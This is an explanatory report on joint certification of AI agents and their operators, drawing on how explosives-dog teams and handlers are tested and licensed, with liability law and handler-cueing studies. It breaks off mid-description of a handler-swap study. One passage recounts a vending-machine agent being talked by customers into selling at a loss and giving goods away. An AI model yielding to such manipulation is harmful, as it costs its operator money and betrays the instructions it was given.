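# Certifying an AI agent together with its human operator

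## The question: certify the system, the operator or the pair

Examiners test an explosives-detection dog and its handler together. Under the American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021), the certificate names one dog and one handler, and a handler with two dogs has to pass separately with each.

AI companies test their models without a human operator. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models asks the developer for a safety report before a model goes on the market. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that this report describes the test results and safeguards for one version of the model. It does not cover the businesses that will later run the model.

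This question mattered less when models only produced text for a person to read. Models now also place orders, change files and send messages, and the results depend partly on who set them to work. To control the risk, a government could approve the AI agent, the person or company that runs it, or the two as a unit, as examiners do with dogs and their handlers. The last option would be a joint licence that names both the agent and its operator and becomes void if either is changed.

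### What an AI agent is and who stands around it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step direction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a system with the technical capacity to plan and execute complex tasks autonomously, with only limited human involvement. There is no agreed wording, so the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists an agent's usual parts instead. A language model receives instructions, draws on stored memory, plans a series of steps and carries them out by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The agent also has controls, such as access limits and requests for human approval, and a log of what it did.

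A six-person joinery firm that fits shelves in customers' homes might subscribe to a purchasing agent. Every evening the agent reads the job list, works out which boards, screws and brackets the firm is short of, compares suppliers' prices and places the orders. One company trained the language model, and another built the agent on top of it. The firm gave the agent logins for four suppliers, a company card and an instruction to keep costs down. When an order exceeds $300, the office manager gets a message on her phone and taps yes or no.

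Both technology companies are developers, a term that covers whoever trains the model or builds the agent. The joinery firm is the operator because it puts the agent to work, sets its permissions and can stop it. The office manager is the supervisor, the person who watches this particular agent's work. In a one-person business, the operator and the supervisor would be the same. Suppliers and customers are affected third parties, who had no say in these arrangements but may be harmed by a mistake.

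Real supply chains involve more parties. EU law distinguishes the provider of the model, the provider of the finished system and the "deployer" (roughly the operator). IMDA adds platform companies and the makers of the tools that agents call. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these toolmakers mostly fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act, although an agent can do very little without tools.

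The operator controls much of what makes an agent risky. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it can do with its tools and permissions) from its autonomy (how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal). The joinery firm could narrow both by lowering the card limit and requiring approval for every order, without a developer changing any code.

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic suggests how much an agent's results can depend on its setting. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how the company had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock competently enough, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked, and finished the month at a loss. Results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially months later, with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as "CEO". The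 same system, installed at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A score from Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to these results, although this was not a clean test of operators, because the customers also changed and could talk the agent into bad bargains.

Joint licensing assumes that somebody is running the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the cases of an owner who dies while the agent keeps running and of owners who hide behind anonymous shell companies. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes platforms where thousands of agents interact and absorb strategies from one another, so a harmful act may not trace back to any one human's choices. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh see two ways to make agents accountable: tie each one to a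 legally responsible human, or give it legal personhood and its own assets, from which a court can order payment. Joint licensing would be a demanding version of the first.

### Certification, licence and liability

Three legal instruments with different functions can apply to the joinery firm's agent. Certification is a finding, after a test, that someone or something meets a stated standard. For dogs, the AAFS Standards Board defines it as a process that attests that a canine team has passed an examination of relevant skills. A certificate provides information but does not by itself authorize anything. A laboratory might certify that a purchasing agent picked the right part in 98 of 100 test orders, and the firm could still lawfully buy an untested rival product.

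A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as driving a car, and the authority that grants it can take it away. Licensing bodies often require a certificate first, which is one reason people confuse the two. The *National Canine Training and Accreditation Scheme Private Industry Explosives Detection Dog Standard* records that British police chiefs required every police explosives dog team to train and gain accreditation under a national scheme from 1 January 2020, which made the accreditation close to a licence.

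The EU's nearest equivalent to an AI licence is the check that a "high-risk" system must pass before sale. Lawmakers have postponed this requirement to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. California and New York placed their heavier duties on large developers, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe. None of these laws creates a permission that names an agent and its operator together.

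Liability concerns who pays after something has gone wrong, and it requires no test or permit beforehand. According to Kolt, it aims to compensate people whom agents harm and to make those who build and run agents more careful. Holding a licence does not usually settle who is liable, and a licensed driver can still be liable for a collision. A certificate may, however, help to show that its holder took care.

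Under negligence, the default rule of liability in common-law countries such as England and the United States, someone who suffers harm can recover from a person who owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been. Suppose the purchasing agent finds the usual wall bracket out of stock and orders a cheaper one with a lower load rating. A joiner fits it, and the shelf later falls on the customer's arm. To win in negligence, the customer has to show that the firm was careless, not merely that the agent chose badly. The firm might have kept using an agent with a record of bad substitutions, let it swap load-bearing parts without asking, or fitted the bracket without reading the packet. If a reasonably careful firm would have done exactly the same, her negligence claim against the firm fails. The main exception to the negligence rule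 is strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

She cannot sue the agent. Kolt cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, under which computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under the *Restatement*, an employer or other principal is also liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising a human agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under that rule, a court in the bracket case would look at how the firm chose the agent and what the office manager was supposed to check.

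Borrowing that rule creates two difficulties. It covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Agency law also tends to make a principal less liable the less control it has over the agent. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could then escape liability by not controlling their programs at all. Kolt's own test is who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to repair it. The joinery firm could have stopped the order by changing one setting, but it may not have the money to repair the harm.

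### Five ways to approve an agent

Approving the system alone takes the least work. One examination covers every copy, and the developer, who knows most about the model, does the work once. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some risks should be handled at this level. Preventing a model from producing prohibited content, for example, is more reliable than having every downstream company build its own filter. But they also strongly criticize relying on this approach. An agent's actions depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, and operators can add to all of these after approval.

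Certifying only the operator places responsibility on whoever chose the agent, let it spend company money and can switch it off. The certificate also stays valid after software updates, which may come every few weeks. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators want the deployer, not the company that sold the model, to be responsible. Practitioners quoted in the paper doubt that deployers can monitor every agent and every decision.

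A regulator could instead approve the agent and its operator separately, much as the law deals with cars and drivers. The argument for this is that developers understand the model and operators understand the job, so the regulator would examine each on what it knows. But nobody would examine whether the two suit each other, and a sound agent may still be a poor fit for a competent operator.

Airline pilots work under a fourth arrangement. A pilot's type rating covers any aircraft of one model, and an operator could likewise qualify for one type of agent. The exam would test how well the operator knows that type's quirks. It wouldn't have to be repeated for every copy, because copies of one software version, unlike dogs, start out identical. The hard part would be deciding when a new model, new tools or new instructions make an agent a new type.

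The remaining option is to approve a named pair. Some failures arise only in the combination, and testing the pair together is the surest way to find them. The AAFS Standards Board's dog standard allows for such failures by defining handler error as any action or cue by the handler that causes the team to perform incorrectly. It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies to software. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams into five types, using features such as who leads, how members communicate and how long the team lasts. They question whether findings from one type hold for another. That is a reason to test the actual pair instead of trusting results from other teams, and also a reason not to assume that what works for dogs and their handlers will work for software and its operators.

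*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity system in China that links each agent to a verified person. The person proves their identity once, then registers each agent's cryptographic key and accepts a digital credential for the link. The authorities can then find out whose agent it is. Checking the operator's identity does not test the pair, because it does not show whether that person runs the agent well.

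The practical differences show up when something changes. At the joinery firm they would look like this:

| What the approval covers | The developer replaces the model | The office manager leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | The developer seeks a new approval | No effect |
| The firm alone | No effect | No effect, unless the approval relied on her skills |
| Agent and firm, separately | The developer seeks a new approval; the firm keeps its own | The agent's approval stands; the firm may have to show that it has a competent successor |
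| The firm, for one type of agent | No effect if the new version is the same type; otherwise the firm qualifies again | The firm may need another qualified person |
| The named pair | The approval lapses | The approval lapses if it names her and stands if it names the firm |

### Who counts as the handler

With a dog there is little doubt about whom to name, because the handler does several jobs at once. The handler keeps control of the dog during the search, and an examiner may fail the team if that control slips. The handler also reads the dog. The AAFS Standards Board requires training in recognising the change in behaviour that comes with a trained odour, a pattern that may be unique to each animal. The draft standard said the handler "interpreted" this pattern. The board's record of comments (AAFS Standards Board, 2021) lists a proposal to use "recognizes" instead, and the published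 standard uses "recognized". The handler also answers for the result, and the required training includes legal paperwork and preparation for testimony in court. If the handler is an employee, though, the employer may well have to pay any compensation.

Companies that run AI agents tend to give these jobs to different people. IMDA describes a system at the accounting firm PwC Singapore that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. For agents in general, IMDA recommends tying each one's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. IMDA regards both the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it as accountable for what it does, however the company divides the jobs.

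Even a firm of six people can split the work. The joinery company is legally responsible, and its office manager uses her phone to approve orders above $300. The cheap brackets cost $40, so she doesn't have to approve them. The first person to look at them is the joiner who opens the box in the customer's hallway, and he may not know that an agent ordered them.

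## How explosives-dog teams are certified

The explosives standard of the AAFS Standards Board, usually called Standard 092, is the fullest public description of how examiners test a dog and its handler together. The board approved it in July 2021, and the American National Standards Institute did so that December. According to the foreword, the field had no industry standard when the drafting committee began work. Standard 092 has no legal force of its own, but police forces and security companies can adopt it as a baseline or tighten it.

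### Standard 092, from training to certificate

The handler and the dog first train separately. The handler's course covers explosives safety, first aid for people and dogs, how odour spreads through a room, and how to use voice, lead and rewards. It also covers cognitive bias, because a handler who already suspects a particular suitcase may think the dog has alerted to it when it hasn't.

Trainers teach the dog to obey commands and to give a "final response", the signal that it has reached the source of a trained odour. With explosives this signal has to be passive, such as sitting or staring, because a dog that scratches or bites at a bomb might set it off. The dog trains on real explosives from six compulsory groups: TNT, ammonium nitrate, black powder, double-base smokeless powder, PETN-based explosives and RDX-based explosives. PETN and RDX are common in plastic explosives and detonating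 cord. Trainers can add others, such as home-made peroxide explosives, to match the local threat. They also put out distractors, including clean jars, plastic bags and handling gloves, so that the dog does not learn to find the packaging.

The handler and dog then train together until they can pass the exam. The board expects their bond to grow through training, social contact and the handler's daily care of the dog.

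An ordinary explosives team has to search bags or parcels, rooms and vehicles, and complete at least one more search or test from a list that includes open ground, aircraft and odour recognition. For the luggage search, examiners lay out at least ten items about a metre apart and hide explosives in two or more of them. The handler does not know how many hides there are, and the team gets two minutes for every ten items. The building search covers at least three rooms, at least one of which contains no explosives. The vehicle search covers at least ten vehicles, with no more than one hide for every five. A hide normally contains at least a quarter of a pound (0.11 kg) of explosive, and examiners place it at least half an hour before the search. Where possible, they first walk a dog that is not taking the exam through the area, so that even the first candidate encounters another dog's scent.

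The odour-recognition test can be closer to a laboratory exercise. In that version, examiners set out at least 18 identical containers, with explosives in six or more and things like crayons, soap or dog food in another six or more. The team has to find every explosive. The board warns that success in this version does not indicate proficiency in working conditions.

To earn the certificate, a team must find at least 90% of the hidden explosives over the whole exam (its positive alert rate), and its false alert rate may not exceed 10%. The board sets the same two thresholds for each operational search. In a luggage search with two hidden explosives, one miss lowers the positive alert rate to 50%. Read literally, the rules therefore require a team with two explosives in every search to find them all.

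A team can also fail when the dog has done nothing wrong. Besides loss of control, the board lists two handler errors that may justify a fail: letting the dog leave the search area and ignoring the examiner's directions.

The people who routinely train a team may not examine it, and the samples in the exam should not be ones the team has trained on. Most of the exam can be single-blind, meaning the examiner knows where the explosives are but the handler does not. The board recommends making at least one part double-blind, so that nobody present knows, and repeating a double-blind test every six months. It uses "should" for both recommendations but "shall" for the rule on outside examiners, so an agency can leave out the double-blind part and still comply. This matters because experiments on handlers' beliefs suggest that an examiner who knows where the explosives are could give it away without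 meaning to.

The certificate lasts for up to a year, during which the team must train at least 16 hours a month. Handlers may do some of this training alone, though the board does not consider that best practice and requires regular sessions under a competent trainer. Some practice searches must contain nothing to find. A team that fails the exam must complete a written plan to correct the fault before retaking it.

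The handler and the employer keep records of training, tests and real searches under the names of both dog and handler. These records may be used in court as evidence of the team's reliability. For judging proficiency, however, the board excludes unconfirmed alerts from real searches. If a dog alerts by sitting beside a car and the police find nothing, the dog may have made a mistake or smelled a residue too faint for laboratory instruments to detect, and nobody can tell which. A missed explosive will probably not appear in the records, so evidence of proficiency has to come mainly from the staged test.

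### The British scheme and its public register

After the terrorist attacks of 2017, police and government in Britain drew up a scheme for private security companies, because buyers of dog services had no officially recognised accreditation to rely on. The *National Canine Training and Accreditation Scheme* (2021) sets the terms of this scheme, NCTAS-P, which requires the same performance as the police version. It says dogs and handlers are tested in pairs because every dog is unique and its handler has to understand its temperament and ways of working. Dog and handler must therefore "only work as an accredited team".

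The rules explicitly forbid a handler to work with a different dog under the same accreditation, even if that dog has passed with another handler. A handler may belong to at most two teams, and a dog to only one.

NCTAS-P also scores the dog and handler as a pair. Suppose a dog lingers at a cupboard but does not sit. If the handler notices the change in behaviour and correctly declares a hide, the team scores a find. If the handler declares a hide and the cupboard is empty, the assessor records a false alarm. If the cupboard contains an explosive but the handler overlooks the dog's interest, the assessor records a miss, even though the dog may well have smelled the explosive. The team fails at its third false alarm across the four searches.

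The assessors take steps to stop dogs from passing without detecting the smell of explosives. In each search, they put out at least two distracting items and touch or disturb at least six other places without leaving any explosive there. For the odour test, software generates a different layout for every team. The assessors are police or government instructors, and a police force that trained a team may not assess it for its first accreditation.

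Accreditation lasts 12 months. To renew it, the pair must pass the exam again, show 100 hours of further training, and have taken part in at least four real searches during the year. If the handler has been away from work for more than 90 days, the assessor treats the pair as a new team. A pair that fails loses any time left on its accreditation and gets one more attempt within 60 days. Supervisors can also withdraw accreditation between exams if performance slips.

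Buyers can check all this in a public register, *Find an accredited explosives detection dog team* (2021), which the government first published in August 2021 and has since updated about forty times. The edition of 18 August 2026, the *List of accredited explosives detection dog teams (CSV)* (2026), has 94 entries. Each one gives the handler's security licence number, the dog's name, breed, colour and microchip number, the company, and the accreditation's expiry date. A stadium's security manager could check the licence and the chip against the list before letting the team start work. A register of AI agents and their operators could work in a similar way.

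About twenty handlers appear twice, each time with a different dog. Two of them work with one dog for a company and with the other independently, so each entry belongs to the pair, regardless of employer. Entries also disappear from the list. In the *List of accredited explosives detection dog teams (CSV)* (2026) of 19 May, a yellow Labrador called Millie was accredited until 12 August, and she was no longer on the list of 18 August.

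A spreadsheet seems to have rounded most of the microchip numbers in the August file, and about twenty dogs are now listed under the same number. The May list gave at least some of the numbers in full. A register of teams is only useful if it identifies both the handler and the dog, and this error has made it much harder to check the dog's identity.

### Where the law requires a certified pair

Neither Standard 092 nor the NCTAS-P document forbids uncertified teams from working. Other rules do, and they come closer to a joint licence.

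At European airports, an explosives dog may screen luggage, cargo or people only when the handler approved to work with it is present, under rules that the European Commission (2023) consolidated in January 2023. Those rules required approval of the dog and the handler "independently and in combination as a team". Under an amendment that took effect in March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), the handler passes a theory exam and the dog passes an odour-recognition test before the national authority approves the two as a team. A handler and dog that pass their separate tests can still fail to win approval as a team.

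The same amendment restricts each team to the search method and areas for which it has approval. A team approved only for cargo needs further approval to work in the passenger terminal, even with the same dog and handler. The approval procedure must simulate each area in which the team will work, and the authority checks whether the handler can lead the dog and interpret its reactions. The dog must now carry an implanted transponder, whereas the older wording required only "appropriate means" of identification.

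Some US states require by law that a police dog and its handler be certified together. According to the South Dakota Attorney General's *Police Canine Team Certification*, police agencies and officers there may use a dog for the specialities listed in state law only if a state commission has certified the dog and its handler as a team. The commission chooses the evaluator, and the team must renew its certification every year. This has both parts of a licence, because the law bans such use in general and certification lifts the ban for one team.

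Oklahoma's Council on Law Enforcement Education and Training licenses drug and explosives teams under a statute that defines a canine team as "a dog and a handler working together as a team". A dog once certified for drugs can never be certified for explosives, even with a different handler, and vice versa. This is presumably because officers need to know, when the dog sits to signal a find, whether to open the bag or clear the building.

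Oklahoma charges $200 to license a new private team, $100 for each annual renewal and $50 for a retest, according to CLEET's *Canines* page. Government agencies pay nothing. The Oklahoma Administrative Code's *Statutory requirements and fees* requires explosives teams to pass a test each year but exempts police-owned teams that hold an annual certificate from one of several listed bodies, such as the North American Police Work Dog Association. In its explosives guidelines, CLEET also lets approved national associations choose the odours, amounts and search areas for their tests, so two teams with the same standing in Oklahoma may have passed rather different tests.

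The three most detailed schemes agree on annual renewal. They differ on how many partners a dog or handler may have, and even more on training between exams:

| | Standard 092 | NCTAS-P | EU airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs per handler | No stated limit; one exam for each dog | Two | Two |
| Handlers per dog | One on each certificate | One | One, or two for remote scent tracing |
| Minimum training after approval | 16 hours a month | 100 hours a year | 4 hours in every six weeks, unless the dog practises on all the required materials weekly |

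Maintenance training comes to 192 hours a year under Standard 092, 100 in Britain and about 35 at European airports. If a team's skill fades as quickly as annual renewal implies, these cannot all be the right amount of training to maintain it.

### What happens when a dog changes handlers

A dog may need a new handler when its current one resigns, falls ill or retires. The British *National Canine Training and Accreditation Scheme* has the clearest terms for this change. It suggests a three-week course when an experienced handler takes over a dog that has already worked in the role. With an untrained dog, the same handler would need about six weeks, and a complete novice eight to ten. These are guide figures, and a team that learns quickly may finish earlier. The dog and handler then take the exam for new teams. The dog's training record goes to the new handler, and the employer must note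 the change and the reason for it.

The guide figures give a rough idea of how much a new pair has to rebuild. An experienced handler and a trained dog keep most of what they know, but they still need half as long together as the handler would need with a beginner dog. NCTAS-P also uses re-pairing as a remedy when a team fails its second attempt. The employer may try the dog with another handler, or the handler with another dog.

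A dog approved for remote scent tracing may have two handlers, which is the EU's one real exception to its single-handler rule. In this method, staff draw air from a consignment through a filter and bring the filter to the dog, which never searches the cargo itself. The regulation gives no reason for the exception, but presenting samples involves fewer decisions than steering a dog around a warehouse, so a second handler may be easier to add.

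Elsewhere the rules leave little room for substitutes. A British company can give a handler a second dog to work with when the first is lame, but each dog can have only one handler. If the handler breaks a leg, the dog must stop work too, unless the company ends the old team and puts the dog through training and an exam with a new handler. The employer bears this expense, which is the main running cost of certifying pairs.

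### Whether a good score predicts good searching

The committee that drafted Standard 092 relied on experts' judgement, and nobody had yet tested whether teams that do well on the exam also do well at work. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, made a first attempt to test this with 56 working teams from police forces, government and private companies. They held trials in an office building in the south-west of the United States, a university in the south-east and a prison in the west. Over two days at each site, the teams did searches from Standard 092 and "real-world scenarios" meant to resemble actual jobs. When a dog alerted, the handler reported the alert and its location, and an evaluator told the handler at once whether the call was right.

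None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day reached the pass mark. The best team found 88% of the explosives, with a false alert rate of 6%. Seven others found 70% or more, and 36 found half or fewer.

The result is alarming because these dogs were already in service. Unfamiliar material probably explains part of it. Four of the six compulsory explosives are expensive or difficult to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, at another organisation's exam. At the south-western site, teams found one explosive 8% of the time on the first day and 50% on the second. Parcels caused similar trouble. The organisers at that site had taped the boxes shut, as a bomber presumably would, but many handlers said they normally trained with open ones. Teams there picked out the box with one particular explosive only 5% of the time on the first day and 67% on the second,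 compared with 70% and 100% at the south-eastern site, where the boxes had no tape.

Practice cannot explain all of the change in results between days. Only 12 of the 20 south-western teams did the parcel search on the second day, so some of the improvement may come from a change in who took part. At the western site, the detection rate for the explosive that teams generally found most easily fell from 92% to 35% from one day to the next. Karpinsky and colleagues mention fatigue, hot weather and nerves as possible causes, but measured none of them. Each day ran from about 8:30 am to 5 pm.

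The exam may also be harder than others. Some rival certificates in the United States use smaller rooms or leave out the odour-recognition test. Their pass marks are not necessarily lower. The North American Police Work Dog Association, for example, requires at least 91.6% and permits one miss. A score of 90% means little without knowing the test conditions, so a dog can hold a respectable certificate and still do badly on Standard 092.

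The results are encouraging for the standard, because teams that scored higher on the Standard 092 searches generally scored higher on the realistic scenarios. The eight best teams averaged 79% on the standard searches and 86% on the scenarios. Teams that scored between 36% and 50% on the standard searches averaged 38% on the scenarios, and those at 35% or below averaged 29%. Two teams were exceptions, with middling scores on the standard searches but 80% and 100% on the scenarios. Scores on the two kinds of search were similar in the south-west (41% and 45%) and the south-east (62% and 65%). In the west, teams scored lower on the scenarios (30%) than on the standard searches (44%).

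This evidence is weaker than it looks. The scenarios gave the teams 248 chances to find an explosive, an average of between four and five per team, so a perfect score could mean only four finds. Both kinds of search also took place on the same days and at the same sites, where heat or nerves would have lowered both scores together. Since no team passed, the trial could not compare teams above the 90% pass mark with teams below it. The results suggest that better scores go with better searching, but they cannot show that 90% is the right pass mark.

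The trials were single-blind, and Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have given handlers unintentional clues. Such clues would more likely have raised the detection rates than lowered them, so a double-blind test might have produced even lower rates.

The standard needs a threshold for false alerts as well as one for finds. The south-eastern teams found the most explosives but also gave the most false alerts, 13% on the standard searches (without the odour test) and 15% on the scenarios. Karpinsky and colleagues think these teams may have been more willing to call an alert, rather than better at telling explosives from other things. A handler who calls an alert at the first twitch of the dog's head will find more explosives but also cause more needless evacuations. If the standard counted only finds, that handler would seem to be the best. A marker pen, which trainers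 commonly use to label their containers, caused the most false alerts of any object.

### How much ten hidden targets can show

An exam built to Standard 092's minimum sizes has between six and a dozen hidden explosives. That sample is so small that luck has a large effect on the result.

If an exam has ten targets and only the overall rule applies, a team needs at least nine finds to pass. A team that finds 80% of targets in the long run has about a 27% chance of finding exactly nine (10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2) and about an 11% chance of finding all ten (0.8¹⁰), so its chance of passing is about 38%. A team whose true rate is 90%, exactly what the board requires, passes about 74% of the time and fails about 26% of the time through bad luck.

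The table adds two other true rates and two other pass rules. The middle column gives the results if the team may not miss any target. The threshold for each search has the same effect when no search has more than a few targets.

| True rate of finding a target | Finds at least 9 of 10 | Finds all 10 | Finds at least 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 38% | 11% | 0.6% |
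| 90% | 74% | 35% | 58% |
| 95% | 91% | 60% | 99% |

Requiring a perfect score fails most of the weak teams, but also about two-thirds of the teams that meet the standard. Using more targets works much better. With a hundred, the 80% team almost never passes and the 95% team almost always does. A team exactly at the pass mark has about a 50% chance of passing, however long the exam.

If half the applicants were 80% teams and half were 90% teams, about a third of the certificates from the ten-target exam would go to the 80% teams. Retakes make this worse. A second attempt, with no real improvement since the first, raises an 80% team's chance of passing from 38% to 61%. Standard 092 requires a corrective plan before a retake, but this helps only if the plan makes the team better.

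The calculation assumes that every target is equally hard and that one miss does not make another more likely. The first assumption was false in the trial, where detection rates varied greatly between explosives. Even so, bad luck cannot explain why all 54 teams failed. Each team in that trial had about 18 targets to find in the Standard 092 searches. If every team's true detection rate had been 90%, roughly two dozen of them should have reached the mark for finds. The best team, though, may well have failed because of bad luck. It found 88% of its targets, and with so few targets, one more find would have taken it past 90%.

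Examiners can't easily hide a hundred explosives for a test, because dogs tire, the samples are dangerous and expensive, and each search needs a fresh space. Karpinsky and colleagues had trouble finding buildings with enough rooms, and at the first site they had to reuse the same rooms on the second day.

Most of these limits do not apply to software. A laboratory could give copies of the joinery firm's purchasing agent a thousand different job lists overnight. If the pass mark were 900 correct orders, an agent with a true rate of 80% would practically never pass, and one at 92% would pass about 99% of the time. The job lists would have to resemble the firm's real work, just as a parcel search should use taped boxes. But a joint licence would also cover the office manager who supervises the agent, and she cannot judge a thousand orders in a night. She might manage a few dozen before she tired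 or started approving orders out of habit. Her part of the exam would therefore be about as short as a dog handler's, however long the examiner made the agent's part.

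## How much of a dog's result depends on its handler

Certifying pairs is worth the expense only if the same dog would get different results with another handler. A handler can spoil a search by hinting to the dog where to signal, or by misreading a dog that has found something. The dog may also work badly for a person it doesn't know. In each case the result is whatever the handler reports, because, as Karpinsky and colleagues point out, the handler calls the alert.

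### Eighteen teams and nothing to find

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) ran the best-known experiment on this question, published as *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*. They recruited 18 teams from law-enforcement agencies. According to UC Davis (2011), where the three researchers worked, every team was certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. The dogs had two to seven years' experience, and the most experienced handler had 18 years.

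The teams searched four rooms in a church, which the researchers chose because it had probably never contained drugs or explosives. They told the handlers that each room might hold up to three of the scents their dogs knew, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked the scent's location. In fact, no room contained a target scent. One room was a control, one had only the red paper, one had hidden sausage and tennis balls to attract the dog, and one had the paper and the decoys in the same place. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes at a time, in an order that varied between teams. When a handler reported an alert, an observer wrote down the location.

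The teams made 144 searches, and none should have produced an alert. The handlers reported 225 alerts, or about three for every two searches. According to *Cueing and Probable Cause* (2011), a critique by Ensminger, a lawyer who writes about police dogs, and Papet, a dog trainer, only 15% of the searches ended without an alert. Just one team seems to have completed all eight of its searches without a false alert.

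The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms, but in the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than anywhere else. The paper, which was a hint to the handlers, also led to more alerts than the sausage and tennis balls, which were there to tempt the dogs.

This is good evidence that a handler's belief affects where a team alerts. It is weaker evidence about how many false alerts belief causes, because the handlers expected to find something in all four rooms, including the control. Measuring that would have required a comparison group of handlers who thought the rooms were empty.

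It is also unclear how the belief turned into alerts. One possibility is cueing, in which the handler signals to the dog, often unknowingly, and the dog responds with its trained behaviour. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to tiny movements by the people watching. Papet, who has trained and tested dog teams for homeland security work, saw handlers cue their dogs by slowing down, tightening the lead, staring at a hiding place or reaching for the reward too early. Alternatively, the dogs may have done nothing unusual, and the handlers saw alerts because they expected them.

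Nobody filmed the searches, so we can't tell how much of the error came from handlers cueing their dogs and how much from handlers imagining alerts. Lit, who used to handle detection dogs, told UC Davis that someone should repeat the experiment with video. The difference matters for training, since a handler who cues has to learn to move differently, and one who imagines alerts has to learn what a real one looks like. It matters less for certification, because either way the team gets the wrong answer, and testing the dog with a neutral handler would not have revealed the problem.

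### The objections to the experiment

Trainers and handlers were furious about the study. Cynthia Otto, who runs a working-dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that people felt the researchers had "duped" them. About seven years later, Lit told NPR that the study had been "a real career-ender" because handlers would no longer cooperate with her research.

The experiment required deception, but this limits which real searches it resembles. Ensminger and Papet compare it to a case in which police have watched a suspect drive off with a pound of marijuana and then leave the car without it. A handler who hears this will expect an alert, and will usually be right. At an ordinary traffic stop, however, the officer has only a hunch. Ensminger and Papet conclude that courts should let defendants cite the study but decide in each case how much weight to give it.

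Their other main objection is about stray odour. To keep up the pretence, an experimenter carried bagged marijuana and gunpowder into all four rooms at the start of each testing day and briefly set them down by the door. Lit and her co-authors reported that no dog alerted at that spot, but they had no comparison room that the samples had never entered. The rooms also contained art supplies and a first-aid kit, and some dogs alerted to the kit.

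Some of the 225 alerts may therefore have been responses to a real smell, so the total may overstate how often the dogs were wrong. But stray odour would not have collected around the red paper, where the alerts clustered, so the central finding still holds.

### Telling some handlers how many targets there are

Nine years later, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) published a follow-up, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, in which they used no deception and filmed the dogs. They tested 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, whose dogs search for essential oils in competitions. Each team searched three areas. The first two contained one target each, and the third contained only plastic gloves as a distraction. Half of the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets and that one area had none. The others knew only that there were three areas to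 search.

Sport handlers who did not know the number of targets searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer on average than those who did, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Among the professionals, the difference in search time was only seven seconds, which could easily be chance.

Knowing the number of targets made no detectable difference to false alerts. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave at least one. Eight sport handlers knew there were two targets and had already found both, so they could have worked out that nothing was left, but two of them still called an alert.

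DeChant and her co-authors changed the handlers' beliefs much less than the church experiment did, if at all, so the two results may not conflict. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups gave similar answers about whether they had expected a target in the third area. Many teams had also missed one of the earlier targets, so a handler who knew there were two could reasonably think that one was still to come. The study had only ten professional teams in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The result suggests that a vague hint about the number of targets does little harm, but it does not show that a handler who firmly expects a bomb in a particular suitcase will search it impartially.

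Unlike the church experiment, the video could show how dogs behaved when their team missed a target. Dogs in professional teams had spent on average 9.5 seconds longer sniffing at the hiding place than at a similar spot nearby, and sport dogs three seconds longer. Many of these dogs had apparently noticed the odour without giving their trained signal. A handler who knew the dog well might have seen the change in behaviour and taken it back to search again, so some of the misses may have been partly the handler's fault.

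DeChant and her co-authors did a second experiment to see whether the person running a test gives away the answer. Fourteen of the professional teams and all 39 sport teams did one search while the experimenter watched and another while she faced a wall. Their accuracy was about the same in both. They called the second condition double-blind. Under *Double-Blind Assessment* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, the assessor must not know even whether there is a target, but this experimenter knew where it was and had told the handlers that she knew. As a researcher, she also knew how to avoid unintentional cues. DeChant and colleagues acknowledge that a local examiner who wants a colleague's dog to pass might give more of them.

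### Giving the dog to a stranger

These experiments varied what the handler believed but kept each dog with the same handler. Giving the dog to someone else tests the case for pair certification more directly. Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (*You Are Not My Handler!*, 2018) did this in Australia with nine dogs: four Border Collies, four Labradors and a greyhound.

The dogs worked with two women of similar height, build and experience with dogs. Handler 1 had trained them five days a week for three months to find tiger droppings. Handler 2 first met them on the first day of testing. She had received notes on each dog's personality, and she practised with the dogs for about half an hour under Handler 1's guidance.

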